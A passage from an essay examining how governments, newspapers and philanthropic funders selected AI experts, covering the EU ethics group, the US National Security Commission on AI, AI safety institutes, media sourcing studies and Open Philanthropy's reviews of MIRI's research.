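Metzinger had lost the argument over red lines, so his account is partisan, though Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC gave Klöver and Fanta a similar account. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the trade association DigitalEurope, thought the group very diverse. In an article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger himself called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best in the world on the subject. The debate about ethics did not replace regulation, even if companies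 had hoped it would. The Commission proposed a binding law in April 2021, using five of the group's seven requirements, and the AI Act of 2024 banned social scoring after all.

Industry's share of the seats explains less about how the group handled catastrophic risk. An early draft had a section on long-term dangers, such as systems that become intelligent enough to escape human control. Metzinger thought these scenarios very unlikely but did not want to ignore them. The two members who threatened to withdraw over the section, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, were both academics, Klöver and Fanta report. The group cut the section to a footnote recording that some members took such risks seriously and many others considered them unrealistic. The call for applications had listed philosophers and neuroscientists among the experts wanted, but no one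 who had studied the loss of control.

Outsiders could not easily check for conflicts of interest. When EUobserver asked to see the independent members' declarations, the Commission refused because they contained personal data. One possible conflict was that Floridi's laboratory had funding from Google and Microsoft, which he said did not influence his advice. The Commission may well have examined such ties before appointing people, but outsiders could not tell whether it had.

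### Appointment by statute: the National Security Commission on AI

In August 2018 Congress created a commission to study what AI meant for American security and wrote into the law who would choose its 15 members. The Defense Department picked two and the Commerce Department one. The chair and the senior minority member of each of six congressional committees picked one apiece, so Republicans and Democrats in Congress filled six places each.

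The two parties chose similar people. Inside Defense recorded who appointed whom. On the House Armed Services Committee, the Republican chair chose Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and the senior Democrat chose Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Other Republicans picked Safra Catz, the head of Oracle, and Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business. The Defense Department picked Andrew Moore shortly before he left Carnegie Mellon for Google. Horvitz, Moore and Steve Chien, who made up a fifth of the commission, had all testified at Ted Cruz's hearing in 2016. Mark Warner, a Democrat, first named a fellow senator, Martin Heinrich. When the Senate Ethics Committee advised that Heinrich could not serve, Warner chose Chris Darby, the head of the CIA-backed investment fund In-Q-Tel.

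The law thus ensured a balance between the parties, and the appointers looked for seniority. Neither the law nor the appointers did much to bring in people who doubted the value of military AI or studied its catastrophic risks. Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, the agency behind the forecasting tournaments, probably had the most relevant experience of judging experts of any member. A Republican committee chair chose him, but the law did not require a member with that kind of experience.

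It was also unclear how far members could separate their advice from their business interests. Amazon and Oracle were fighting in court over a huge Pentagon cloud contract when Jassy and Catz joined. Schmidt, the commission's chair, invested in several AI start-ups during his term. CNBC examined those investments in 2022 and found no sign that he had broken any ethics rule. It also pointed out that the commission was designed as an outside group of industry participants. Schmidt filed a 38-page ethics disclosure, according to records that the privacy group EPIC obtained, but disclosing holdings cannot show whether a commissioner would have given different advice without them.

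The commission also worked in private for its first year, when it met five times as a full body and received more than 100 briefings. EPIC sued, and in June 2020 a federal judge ordered the commission to announce its meetings, open them to the public and publish its records. Its final report, in March 2021, recommended risk assessments and an independent auditor for government AI. It proposed none of the binding limits on AI that EPIC had urged, and it did not endorse a ban on autonomous weapons. A commission with more critics on it might have decided differently, although its mandate from Congress was to advance the development of AI for national security.

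### Direct recruitment: London and Washington

On 24 May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. Their joint statement listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. The executives were invited because they ran the three leading AI laboratories. They probably knew more than anyone else about what the next models would do, but they also had the most to gain from favourable rules.

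The government had announced a taskforce on the most advanced models a month earlier, with an initial £100 million. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce. Ministers knew his views, because in April he had published an essay in the *Financial Times* urging governments to slow the race to "God-like AI". The taskforce's first progress report, in September, named an advisory board of seven. The board's two AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, both took the risk of losing control of AI very seriously. Three other members worked in national security, including the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and none of the seven was a prominent sceptic of catastrophic risk.

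This method gave the government people who had built or tested the systems, which it had lacked. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced its own institute the same month. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reported that the British institute had dozens of researchers, including some of the world's best specialists in AI safety, while the American one had around a dozen staff. It put their budgets at £100 million until 2030 for Britain and $10 million for 2024–25 for the United States. The British budget works out at about £14 million a year over roughly seven years, so the gap was smaller than the totals suggest. Neither institute could regulate, and both worked closely with the companies whose models they tested. Critics told governments that this closeness could compromise the institutes'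 impartiality. Hiring staff from the same small community as the companies' safety teams made cooperation easier and probably made the criticism harder to answer.

Christiano was the American institute's most disputed choice. In April 2024 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced that he would be its head of AI safety and design tests of the most capable models. His technical record made him an obvious candidate. He had helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release. He had also said publicly that there was perhaps a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people died.

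A month before the announcement, VentureBeat reported that some staff at NIST, which housed the institute, were threatening to resign over the expected appointment. They feared that Christiano's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and whose donors funded much of the research on AI risk, would damage NIST's reputation for objectivity. They also complained that managers had rushed the process. As far as the report shows, nobody disputed that he could do the work. The report relied on anonymous sources, so it is impossible to tell how many people felt this way, but it is a rare public account of government scientists judging their own government's choice of AI expert.

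Officials who recruit advisers directly can find skilled people by asking others in the field who is best, but they will struggle to detect errors that the whole circle shares. A minister who starts with Hogarth will probably hear of Bengio and Christiano, but one who starts elsewhere will hear of others. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill in September 2024, for example, he turned for advice to experts including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, a prominent opponent of the bill. Officials in both Britain and California chose advisers whose views on the main question were already public.

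### Nomination by countries: Bletchley and after

For the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government chose which countries, companies and organisations to invite, and those invited chose whom to send. The government gave most weight to those with power over the most advanced systems, so it invited the large American laboratories and China, whose government sent a vice-minister. It also invited some critics of the industry, such as the AI Now Institute. On the eve of the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, signed an open letter complaining that the workers and communities most affected by AI had little part in it. The complaint was fair, but the government had designed the summit around dangers from future models and had chosen its guests accordingly.

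The governments at Bletchley agreed to support a scientific report on AI safety, and Britain asked Bengio to chair it. He had already testified to the US Senate and joined the taskforce's board, and each appointment probably made the next one look safer.

Thirty countries, the EU and the UN each nominated an adviser for the first edition, which appeared in interim form in May 2024. None of the writers worked for an AI company. This rule was a stricter version of Goldman's test of interests than the EU's expert group or the National Security Commission had applied. It also excluded the people with the best knowledge of unreleased models, because they worked for AI companies.

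Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) kept this structure for the second full edition. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the panel's members, who gave only technical feedback. Bengio and a team of over 30 writers, mainly from universities, think tanks and non-profit institutes, had full discretion over the text. Staff from 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, commented on drafts. Governments therefore had a stake in the report but did not control it, and the choice of chair mattered more than any one country's choice of nominee. The report named China among the nominating countries, but not the United States.

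Bengio's senior advisers included people who disagreed with him. Among the 24 advisers to the 2026 edition were Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a leading critic of predictions that AI will soon transform the world or escape control. The 2026 report concentrated on risks that arise at the frontier of AI and dropped bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. This narrower scope made some kinds of expert less relevant before anyone considered names. Countries did not have to consider forecasting skill when they nominated their advisers, but the report's writers did draw on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

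Outsiders can tell from a nomination that a government is content for someone to represent it, but not whether it picked its best scientist, its most loyal official or whoever was free to travel. They also can't tell whether nominees rely on the same sources, so nominees from 30 governments may not offer 30 independent opinions.

The UN's selection process was more open. In October 2023 António Guterres, the Secretary-General, named 39 people to a High-level Advisory Body on AI, about one for every 50 nominations. They served in a personal capacity, and he sought a mix of regions, sexes and professions. Unlike Bengio's report, the body gave industry a central place. James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, was one of its two chairs, and Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, was a member. A body that has to propose international rules needs people whom governments and companies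 will listen to, but that does not make it well suited to judging a scientific dispute. The body itself recommended a separate scientific panel.

The UN General Assembly created that 40-member panel in August 2025. Anyone qualified may apply through an open call, the Secretary-General recommends a list, and the Assembly appoints the members for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must declare conflicts of interest. The EU had also become stricter by then. For a new scientific panel on general-purpose AI, the European Commission sought 60 people with a doctorate or equivalent experience and required them to be independent of any AI provider, which would have excluded several members of its 2018 group. Four-fifths of them had to come from EU or European Free Trade Association countries. These rules screen well for credentials, independence and geography,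 but they don't test whether a candidate's earlier claims about AI came true.

Much less is known about how Chinese agencies choose. In 2019 China's science ministry set up an expert committee on AI governance under Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, but there is little documentation of how it chose among candidates. Araujo and colleagues found little information about the Chinese AI Safety Network, which some analysts had compared to the Western institutes. It had no website in Chinese and apparently little government involvement, and they could not tell whether the projects it listed were its own or work its members would have done anyway. Chinese experts are easier to identify when they work with foreigners. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both at Tsinghua, are among the senior advisers to the 2026 safety report, but that is not evidence of whom the ministries in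 Beijing consult.

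## Whom did journalists quote, and why those people?

Newspapers don't publish criteria for choosing experts. A reporter on a deadline decides whom to call, and readers see only the names that end up in print, so researchers have had to infer reporters' preferences by counting those names.

An early count, from 2018, covered eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60 per cent of the articles focused on industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's press release about the research, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019), by the same team, later reported that 33 per cent of unique sources came from industry and 17 per cent from academia. The press release describes 33 per cent of articles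 as based on industry sources. That is a different measure, because the breakdown of unique sources counts each source once, however many articles it appears in.

These figures are weak evidence of whom reporters trusted on risk, because a story about a new phone will quote its maker whatever the reporter thinks of that company's views on AI risk. A more telling figure is that 12 per cent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk, who was famous for cars and rockets.

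### Which academics made the news

The 2019 study looked only at academics. Brennen and colleagues used Google Scholar to find the 150 most-cited people in each of the UK and the US who had an academic email address and listed AI or a related field as their speciality. They searched for each name alongside AI keywords in coverage by 34 British and 80 American news outlets from September 1980 to September 2019. They excluded one British scholar whose data were unreliable, and Alan Turing, who had hundreds of mentions but had died in 1954.

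| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Scholars in the sample | 149 | 150 |
| Scholars with no news mentions | 92 | 84 |
| Ten most-mentioned scholars: share of mentions | 76.9% | 70.0% |
| The same ten: share of citations | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Scholars with a company job | 20 | 29 |
| Their share of mentions | 56.6% | 71.9% |
| Their share of citations | 15.0% | 19.3% |

In the UK and US together, the 16 per cent of scholars who had company jobs received 64.8 per cent of the mentions but only 18.3 per cent of the citations. The ten most-cited scholars got 7.5 per cent of mentions in the UK and 3.6 per cent in the US. Only 12 people had more than 30 mentions, of whom nine had strong industry ties and two were philosophers.

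Scholars with company jobs might differ from the rest in other ways, such as the length of their careers. To allow for this, Brennen and colleagues used negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts in which most people score zero or close to it and a few score very high. The model has the form

log(expected mentions) = a + b₁ × company job + b₂ × citations + b₃ × years in research + b₄ × female + b₅ × field outside computer science.

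Company job, female and field are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The terms add up to the logarithm of the expected number of mentions, so each one multiplies that number. For the UK, the company job coefficient, b₁, was about 3.54, and e^3.54 is about 34.6. The model therefore predicts 34.6 times as many mentions for a British scholar with a company job as for one without, if the two match on everything else in the model. The American figure was 20.6.

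Both figures are very uncertain. The standard errors imply 95 per cent confidence intervals of roughly 11 to 108 for the UK and 9 to 48 for the US. The estimates depend on only 49 people with company jobs, and mentions were so concentrated among a few people that adding or removing one celebrity could change the estimates a lot. A simple comparison of averages gives smaller ratios, about 8 in the UK and 11 in the US, and the larger ones appear only after the model adjusts for the other factors.

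The model can't show what caused what, either, because the team recorded where people worked in 2019 but counted mentions back to 1980, and technology companies were hiring researchers who were already well known. Some of the "academics" were also business leaders, such as Demis Hassabis, who had an academic email address on Google Scholar. A search for his name would also find any DeepMind story that mentioned him, whether or not the reporter had asked for his opinion.

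Brennen and colleagues found no statistically significant link between citations and press mentions, although the British result came close (p = 0.06). Everyone in the sample was among the most-cited AI scholars in their country, so the study can't show whether reporters would quote little-cited scholars as readily. Within this group, having more citations seems to have made little difference to press attention, while having a company job was associated with much more of it, even on the lowest of these estimates.

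### Industry voices after 2019

Canadian reporters also relied on a few experts. Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023), in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, studied newspapers from 2012 to 2021 and found Yoshua Bengio's name nearly 500 times in 344 articles. Geoffrey Hinton was another favourite, while social scientists were "conspicuous in their absence". The researchers thought that Bengio and Hinton had a vested interest in AI's success because they had spent their careers building it, and that they promoted its use in interviews. That interest was a poor guide to what the two men would say about AI's risks. Bengio had already signed the pause letter when the article appeared on 20 April 2023, as the researchers noted, and 11 days later news broke that Hinton had left Google and was warning of AI's dangers.

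After ChatGPT's release, people from companies still dominated the quotes in at least one leading newspaper. Barakat's *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024 and found that 67 per cent of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. Civil society groups supplied 6 per cent, according to Barakat's *Selective Perspectives*. The newspaper called people from companies "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". The sample covered all kinds of AI story, including a court's dismissal of a lawsuit brought by Musk's company X, where reporters would quote company people whether or not they trusted their judgement.

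Later studies of the period just before ChatGPT have distinguished people who interpret AI for readers from people who are merely named. For *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025), trained coders read 1,588 articles published between November 2020 and November 2022 in eight Swiss, German, British and American newspapers, and recorded who put forward each interpretation of AI. Journalists accounted for 62.6 per cent of these interpretations, business people for 13.4, scientists for 11.5 and politicians for 3.2. When a computer program instead counted named people and organisations that were the subject of a sentence, politicians came first with 32.8 per cent. People can appear often in the news without explaining AI to readers, which is another reason for caution about the name counts of 2019. The reporter's own opinion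 of AI may also matter more than the choice of whom to quote.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined how the tone of 208 articles varied with the sources they cited. The articles appeared in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Of these, 155 cited someone from a company, 134 cited an expert with no company tie, and eight cited an activist. Among articles in which everyone cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71 per cent focused mainly on benefits, compared with 12 per cent of those in which nobody did. The study counted university researchers describing their own systems as having a stake.

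This gap doesn't prove that sources determined an article's tone, because a reporter planning a product feature will call different people from one planning an exposé. Journalists also added criticisms of their own, so about a fifth of the articles that cited only interested parties still focused mainly on AI's drawbacks. The share was 38 per cent in the *New York Times* but only 7 per cent in the *Wall Street Journal*. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* also describes coverage in leading American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers between 2020 and 2023 as more critical than researchers had assumed.

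### Why reporters ring the same people

Brennen and colleagues also interviewed 17 British technology journalists, whose accounts explain much of the concentration. Finding a new source takes time, and the person may say nothing usable. One journalist said that "once you find somebody who has got a plausible manner and speaks well," reporters stick with that person, perhaps for too long, particularly in broadcasting. Several worked for tabloids or online outlets that set them traffic targets, which gave them another reason to return to subjects and people that had drawn readers before.

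Companies make it easier for journalists to quote them. One journalist estimated receiving at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Some of the journalists interviewed strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did it regularly. Universities have press offices too, but many can't match the industry's.

Journalists also take quotes from each other. A tabloid reporter admitted to rewriting other outlets' stories, using information that someone else had gathered, and called the practice "bridging the line with stealing". A single interview can therefore put a scientist in several newspapers, and a warning that appears in five places may reflect only one reporter's judgement that the scientist is worth hearing.

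Some journalists also thought that the people building AI were the best qualified to discuss it. One told Dandurand and colleagues that nobody could be better placed to talk about AI than "the one who is actually making it". But building AI, like Hinton's Nobel prize, is better evidence of understanding how AI works than of being able to foresee its effects on society.

A very small number of reporters partly determined who was quoted. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites research by Nguyen and Hekman on 3,098 articles from four American and British outlets over 11 years. One journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of them, or about one in 15. The contacts of such a prolific reporter can affect what many readers believe experts think.

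Habit may also help explain why reporters quote so few women. One British journalist's outlet had begun tracking the gender of its sources because "you always end up going back to certain people". But much of the imbalance arises before reporters choose whom to quote. Women made up 6 per cent of the highly cited scholars in the 2019 study and received 6.7 per cent of the mentions, so reporters as a group roughly reproduced the imbalance in the citation rankings. Women's share of mentions was 11.4 per cent in the US and 1.4 per cent in the UK. *Women who speak about Artificial Intelligence in the Spanish digital press (2017-2021)* (2026) reports a higher share, 23.59 per cent of 4,132 sources, in a count that included every kind of source.

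All these habits favour people who are quick, clear and available. They probably also favour confident people, whether alarmed or dismissive, because a scientist who says the evidence is thin is harder to quote. In the interviews that Brennen and colleagues quote, no journalist mentions checking whether a source's earlier predictions had come true.

### How warnings became news

The first warnings of human extinction from AI to receive wide coverage came mostly from people who did no AI research. In May 2014 the *Independent* published an article arguing that the creation of AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Its authors were the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The newspaper put Hawking's name in the headline. That December, the BBC asked Hawking about the new software that helped him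 communicate, which used a basic form of AI. He replied that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", and news outlets around the world repeated the remark.

Musk's warnings were just as quotable. In August 2014 he recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was like "summoning the demon".

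Hawking had written with Russell and Tegmark, and Musk had been reading Bostrom, so their warnings were less independent than they looked. Much of what they added was a larger audience. In the Canadian newspapers that Dandurand and colleagues studied, Hawking was the most-cited critic of AI, with 71 mentions. But sceptics could easily dismiss a warning whose best-known advocates had never built an AI system.

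By 2021, the leading American newspapers had largely stopped discussing AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Vicsek and colleagues found that only a few of the 208 articles they studied mentioned it. The words "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent, and articles that used them tended to criticise them as hype.

Three events in the spring of 2023 brought it back. The first was a letter proposing a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark had co-founded and Musk had helped fund, released it in late March. By the time most news outlets reported it, more than 1,000 people had signed, including Musk, Bengio and Russell. Bengio and Russell had far better credentials in AI, but Reuters named Musk in its headline. Some of the early signatures were fake, so a reporter on deadline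 could not easily verify even the list of names.

Dandurand and colleagues complained that coverage of the letter centred on "alarmist tropes" and overshadowed existing harms such as racism and the exploitation of workers. They gave examples but no count. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen mentions early research showing that British headlines about generative AI swung between promises to solve society's problems and warnings of imminent danger. But he concludes that coverage of AI as a whole was still mostly positive and led by industry. Both descriptions can be accurate, because readers may remember a few frightening stories longer than hundreds about product launches. Reuters also covered critics of the letter, reporting within days that researchers whose work it cited, including Margaret Mitchell, objected to how it had used their research.

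On 1 May Cade Metz reported in the *New York Times* that Hinton had left Google. Metz had already published a history of deep learning in which Hinton was a central figure. Hinton said he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. This was news partly because he seemed to be speaking against his own interests. But he was 75 and told the BBC that it was time to retire, so he gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have. He also corrected the impression that he had left to criticise Google, saying that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, and that he thought it had acted very responsibly.

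Hinton's departure fitted a familiar story, in which a former employee warns about the technology. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 56 per cent of the articles citing former company employees focused mainly on AI's drawbacks, against 30 per cent of those citing people still at a company. Timnit Gebru, the former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, was an earlier example, though she warned about harms that AI was already causing and Hinton about future ones. He also had the authority of having helped to invent the technology. His change of mind was a much bigger story because reporters had quoted him for years as a champion of deep learning.

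On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The list of signatories justified both the *New York Times* headline, which attributed the warning to "industry leaders", and the BBC's, which attributed it to "experts".

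The statement was 22 words long, short enough for a news report to print in full. It gave no probability or date, so people who put the risk at 1 per cent and people who put it at 50 per cent could both sign it. The long list of signatories therefore showed that many prominent people took the risk seriously, but not how likely they thought it was or why. The BBC also quoted Arvind Narayanan, who said that current AI was nowhere near capable enough for such risks to materialise. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, one AI journalist explained the attraction of these stories by saying that many technologies have transformed society, but people don't see all of them as a threat to human existence.

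### From a headline to a summit

Rishi Sunak's response to the extinction statement is one of the best-documented government reactions to such coverage. The day after its release, he said that reports of an existential risk from AI would concern people, and that the government was "looking very carefully at this". On 7 June his government announced that it would host a global summit on AI safety in the UK. On 26 October, a week before the summit opened at Bletchley Park, he quoted the statement in a speech and attributed it to hundreds of the world's leading AI experts.

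Sunak therefore clearly knew about the coverage, felt he should respond to it and later used the statement to make his case, but it is only an inference that the coverage led to the summit. Only six days before the statement appeared, he had met at Downing Street with the three laboratory heads who signed it. The same people had reached him in private and through the newspapers, and the public record doesn't show which mattered more. The government had also announced its taskforce on advanced AI in April, before Hinton's departure became news. The summit was announced eight days after the statement and had probably been under discussion for longer than that. The most likely effect of the coverage was to make a summit on extreme risks easier to justify to the public.

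In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act responded to the pause letter with an open letter of their own. They found parts of the original alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and they asked Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a summit on AI. That September, von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement in her annual address to the Parliament and called for an international panel to assess AI's risks. The Commission had proposed the AI Act two years before the statement appeared, so the statement can't have prompted the Act.

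## How did funders decide whose judgment to back?

Philanthropic funders, unlike reporters on a deadline, could spend months on a decision, pay specialists to read technical papers, and check a year later what their grants had achieved. Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), the largest philanthropic funder of AI risk work in the period, also published many of its reasons. It explained its choice of experts in more detail than any legislature, ministry or newspaper did, but these accounts are its own, and grantees reviewed several of them before publication.

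### Peer review at the Future of Life Institute

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The letter was broad enough for research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft to sign. Elon Musk then promised $10 million, explaining that leading AI researchers were saying AI safety was important and "I agree with them" (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). He was appealing to the number of experts who held this view, but he had been recommending *Superintelligence* months before the letter, so the signatures probably confirmed what he already believed.

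In its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), the Future of Life Institute promised to choose recipients through confidential peer review by recognised experts, similar to that used by the main US science agencies. Applicants for project grants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words. A panel screened the summaries for relevance and for expected benefit per dollar, which included scientific merit, the chance of success and the team's qualifications. Finalists then wrote a proposal of up to 15 pages for outside reviewers, and a panel of scientists ranked the proposals. Applicants did not need earlier publications on the subject, because the institute wanted to attract newcomers.

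The Future of Life Institute (2015) reported that about 300 teams asked it for a total of about $100 million. It invited roughly the strongest quarter to the second round, and in July it announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million. They included Stuart Russell, Paul Christiano and Manuela Veloso, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that the funder added $1,186,000 because good proposals would otherwise have gone unfunded. The funder also gained some influence over the selection, because Dario Amodei, then one of its advisers and later the head of Anthropic, joined the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to reach the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. In Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017),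 staff took these four successes as a sign that Amodei's presence had been beneficial. The figures hardly support this. A quarter of the 300 proposals reached the second round, and about half of those won grants, compared with 40 per cent of Amodei's ten. The proposals he argued for were probably borderline, so the lower rate does not reflect badly on him, but a grant from a panel that included him is not evidence that the research was good.

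Peer review was better at identifying competent scientists than at judging whether their work had much to do with AI risk. The grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers by 2017, but Open Philanthropy had grown more worried that researchers might relabel work they would have done anyway. Its programme officer Daniel Dewey thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Staff thought nine others were promising enough to consider funding directly, though they had not evaluated any of them in depth. Deep learning was also somewhat under-represented. Open Philanthropy suspected that some strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn because the grants were too small for the effort involved. If so, reviewers never had the chance to assess some experts in what became the dominant technology.

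### Karnofsky's missing experts

Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, had once treated the lack of expert support as the main reason to ignore AI risk. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he recalls coming across the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) ideas in 2007 and feeling unqualified to judge them. He assumed that the relevant experts had strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to state them. By 2012 he thought he had worked out the main one, which was that future AI might be a "tool" that people consult rather than an "agent" that acts on its own goals.

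Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in machine learning. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in AI risk or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack *Superintelligence*, but it received a good deal of positive attention. Russell agreed that there was a problem, Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference persuaded him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) concluded that no academic or other field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on advanced AI.

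Karnofsky interpreted the researchers' silence sensibly. By Goldman's reasoning, their lack of concern was strong evidence only if they had examined the arguments, and Karnofsky found that many had not. He had also predicted how they would receive the book, and he changed his mind when his prediction proved wrong.

Karnofsky's next step is easier to question. With no field to defer to, he resolved to give more weight to arguments that were getting attention from the relevant people in the effective altruism movement. He called the movement the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a natural "peer group". But people who share a funder's aims are not independent judges, and many of them had learned about AI risk from Bostrom and MIRI. Levy describes trust spreading outward in this way. Karnofsky still insisted on investigating unusual ideas thoroughly before backing them, and he said he was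 not certain he had been right to change his mind.

### Twelve reviewers and a day-long meeting

Open Philanthropy made its most elaborate attempt to judge research in 2016, when it considered a grant to MIRI. MIRI was working on "agent foundations", a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should think and make decisions. It hoped the theory would help people design advanced AI that they could understand and control.

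At the funder's request, MIRI submitted five of its best recent results. Four were about "logical uncertainty", the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove. For example, someone who has not calculated a distant digit of pi should think it as likely to be a 5 as a 3, even though the answer is fixed. The fifth was about systems that reason about systems like themselves.

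Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Amodei, Christiano, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and two of them read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. Only Christiano and Dewey assessed the fifth result, which MIRI had not yet written up, because MIRI wanted it kept confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and its relevance to safety. Finally, the staff and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

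Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, more tentatively, that its research agenda had little potential compared with other research the funder might support. It likened MIRI's total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It therefore gave MIRI $500,000 rather than $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

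The individual reviews were more mixed than this verdict. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains three opinions of the paper on self-reasoning systems. The outside reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One adviser thought the work about as promising for AI safety as other research proposed in the field. Another thought it less promising than usual, because the problem it addressed would probably never arise. Both advisers said they were not well qualified to assess its technical quality. The outside reviewer could judge how difficult the work was, but its importance for AI safety depended on what future AI would be like, and nobody had credentials in predicting that.

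Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked Soares, MIRI's executive director, to predict the results. Soares (2016) published his forecasts in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. For one paper on logical uncertainty, he gave a 20 per cent chance that an outside reviewer would call it good, 60 per cent "meh" and 20 per cent bad. He was broadly right about the lukewarm reception but less accurate on details. He gave the self-reasoning paper only a 10 per cent chance of a good outside review, but it received the best one. He also said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, but one found gaps in the central proof of another paper, and MIRI had to publish clarifications.

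MIRI also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. If this was true, the reviews were worth very little. By Bayes's rule, the weight of an unimpressed review is

P(unimpressed | real progress) / P(unimpressed | no progress).

If an unimpressed review is equally likely whether or not MIRI has made real progress, the reviews are no evidence about its progress. If the probability is 50 per cent with real progress and 90 per cent without it, an unimpressed review multiplies the odds of real progress by about 0.56, cutting them by almost half. However, a group doing obscure, worthless work could also predict that reviewers would be unimpressed. Open Philanthropy knew about this problem and saw no compelling alternative to the reviews, apart from the long conversations it was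 already having.

In his reply, Soares accepted many of the criticisms. He agreed that practical AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that by default people would not have a principled understanding of how it reasoned. He suspected that he and the advisers really disagreed about how hard it would be to make AI safe without that understanding, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Reviewers could not settle either question by checking theorems.

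Open Philanthropy gave its uncertainty as a reason to fund MIRI at all. Few people were clearly qualified to assess the work. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about it, and the funder wondered whether this came from a deeper understanding. But he also had the closest ties to MIRI. He had collaborated with it, and Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff partly to keep joint papers out of the review. Open Philanthropy also wanted to reward MIRI for describing the problem of AI's goals early and in detail, and to compensate its staff for the time they had spent on the review. It thought it could justify any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and it chose the amount that best signalled its attitude.

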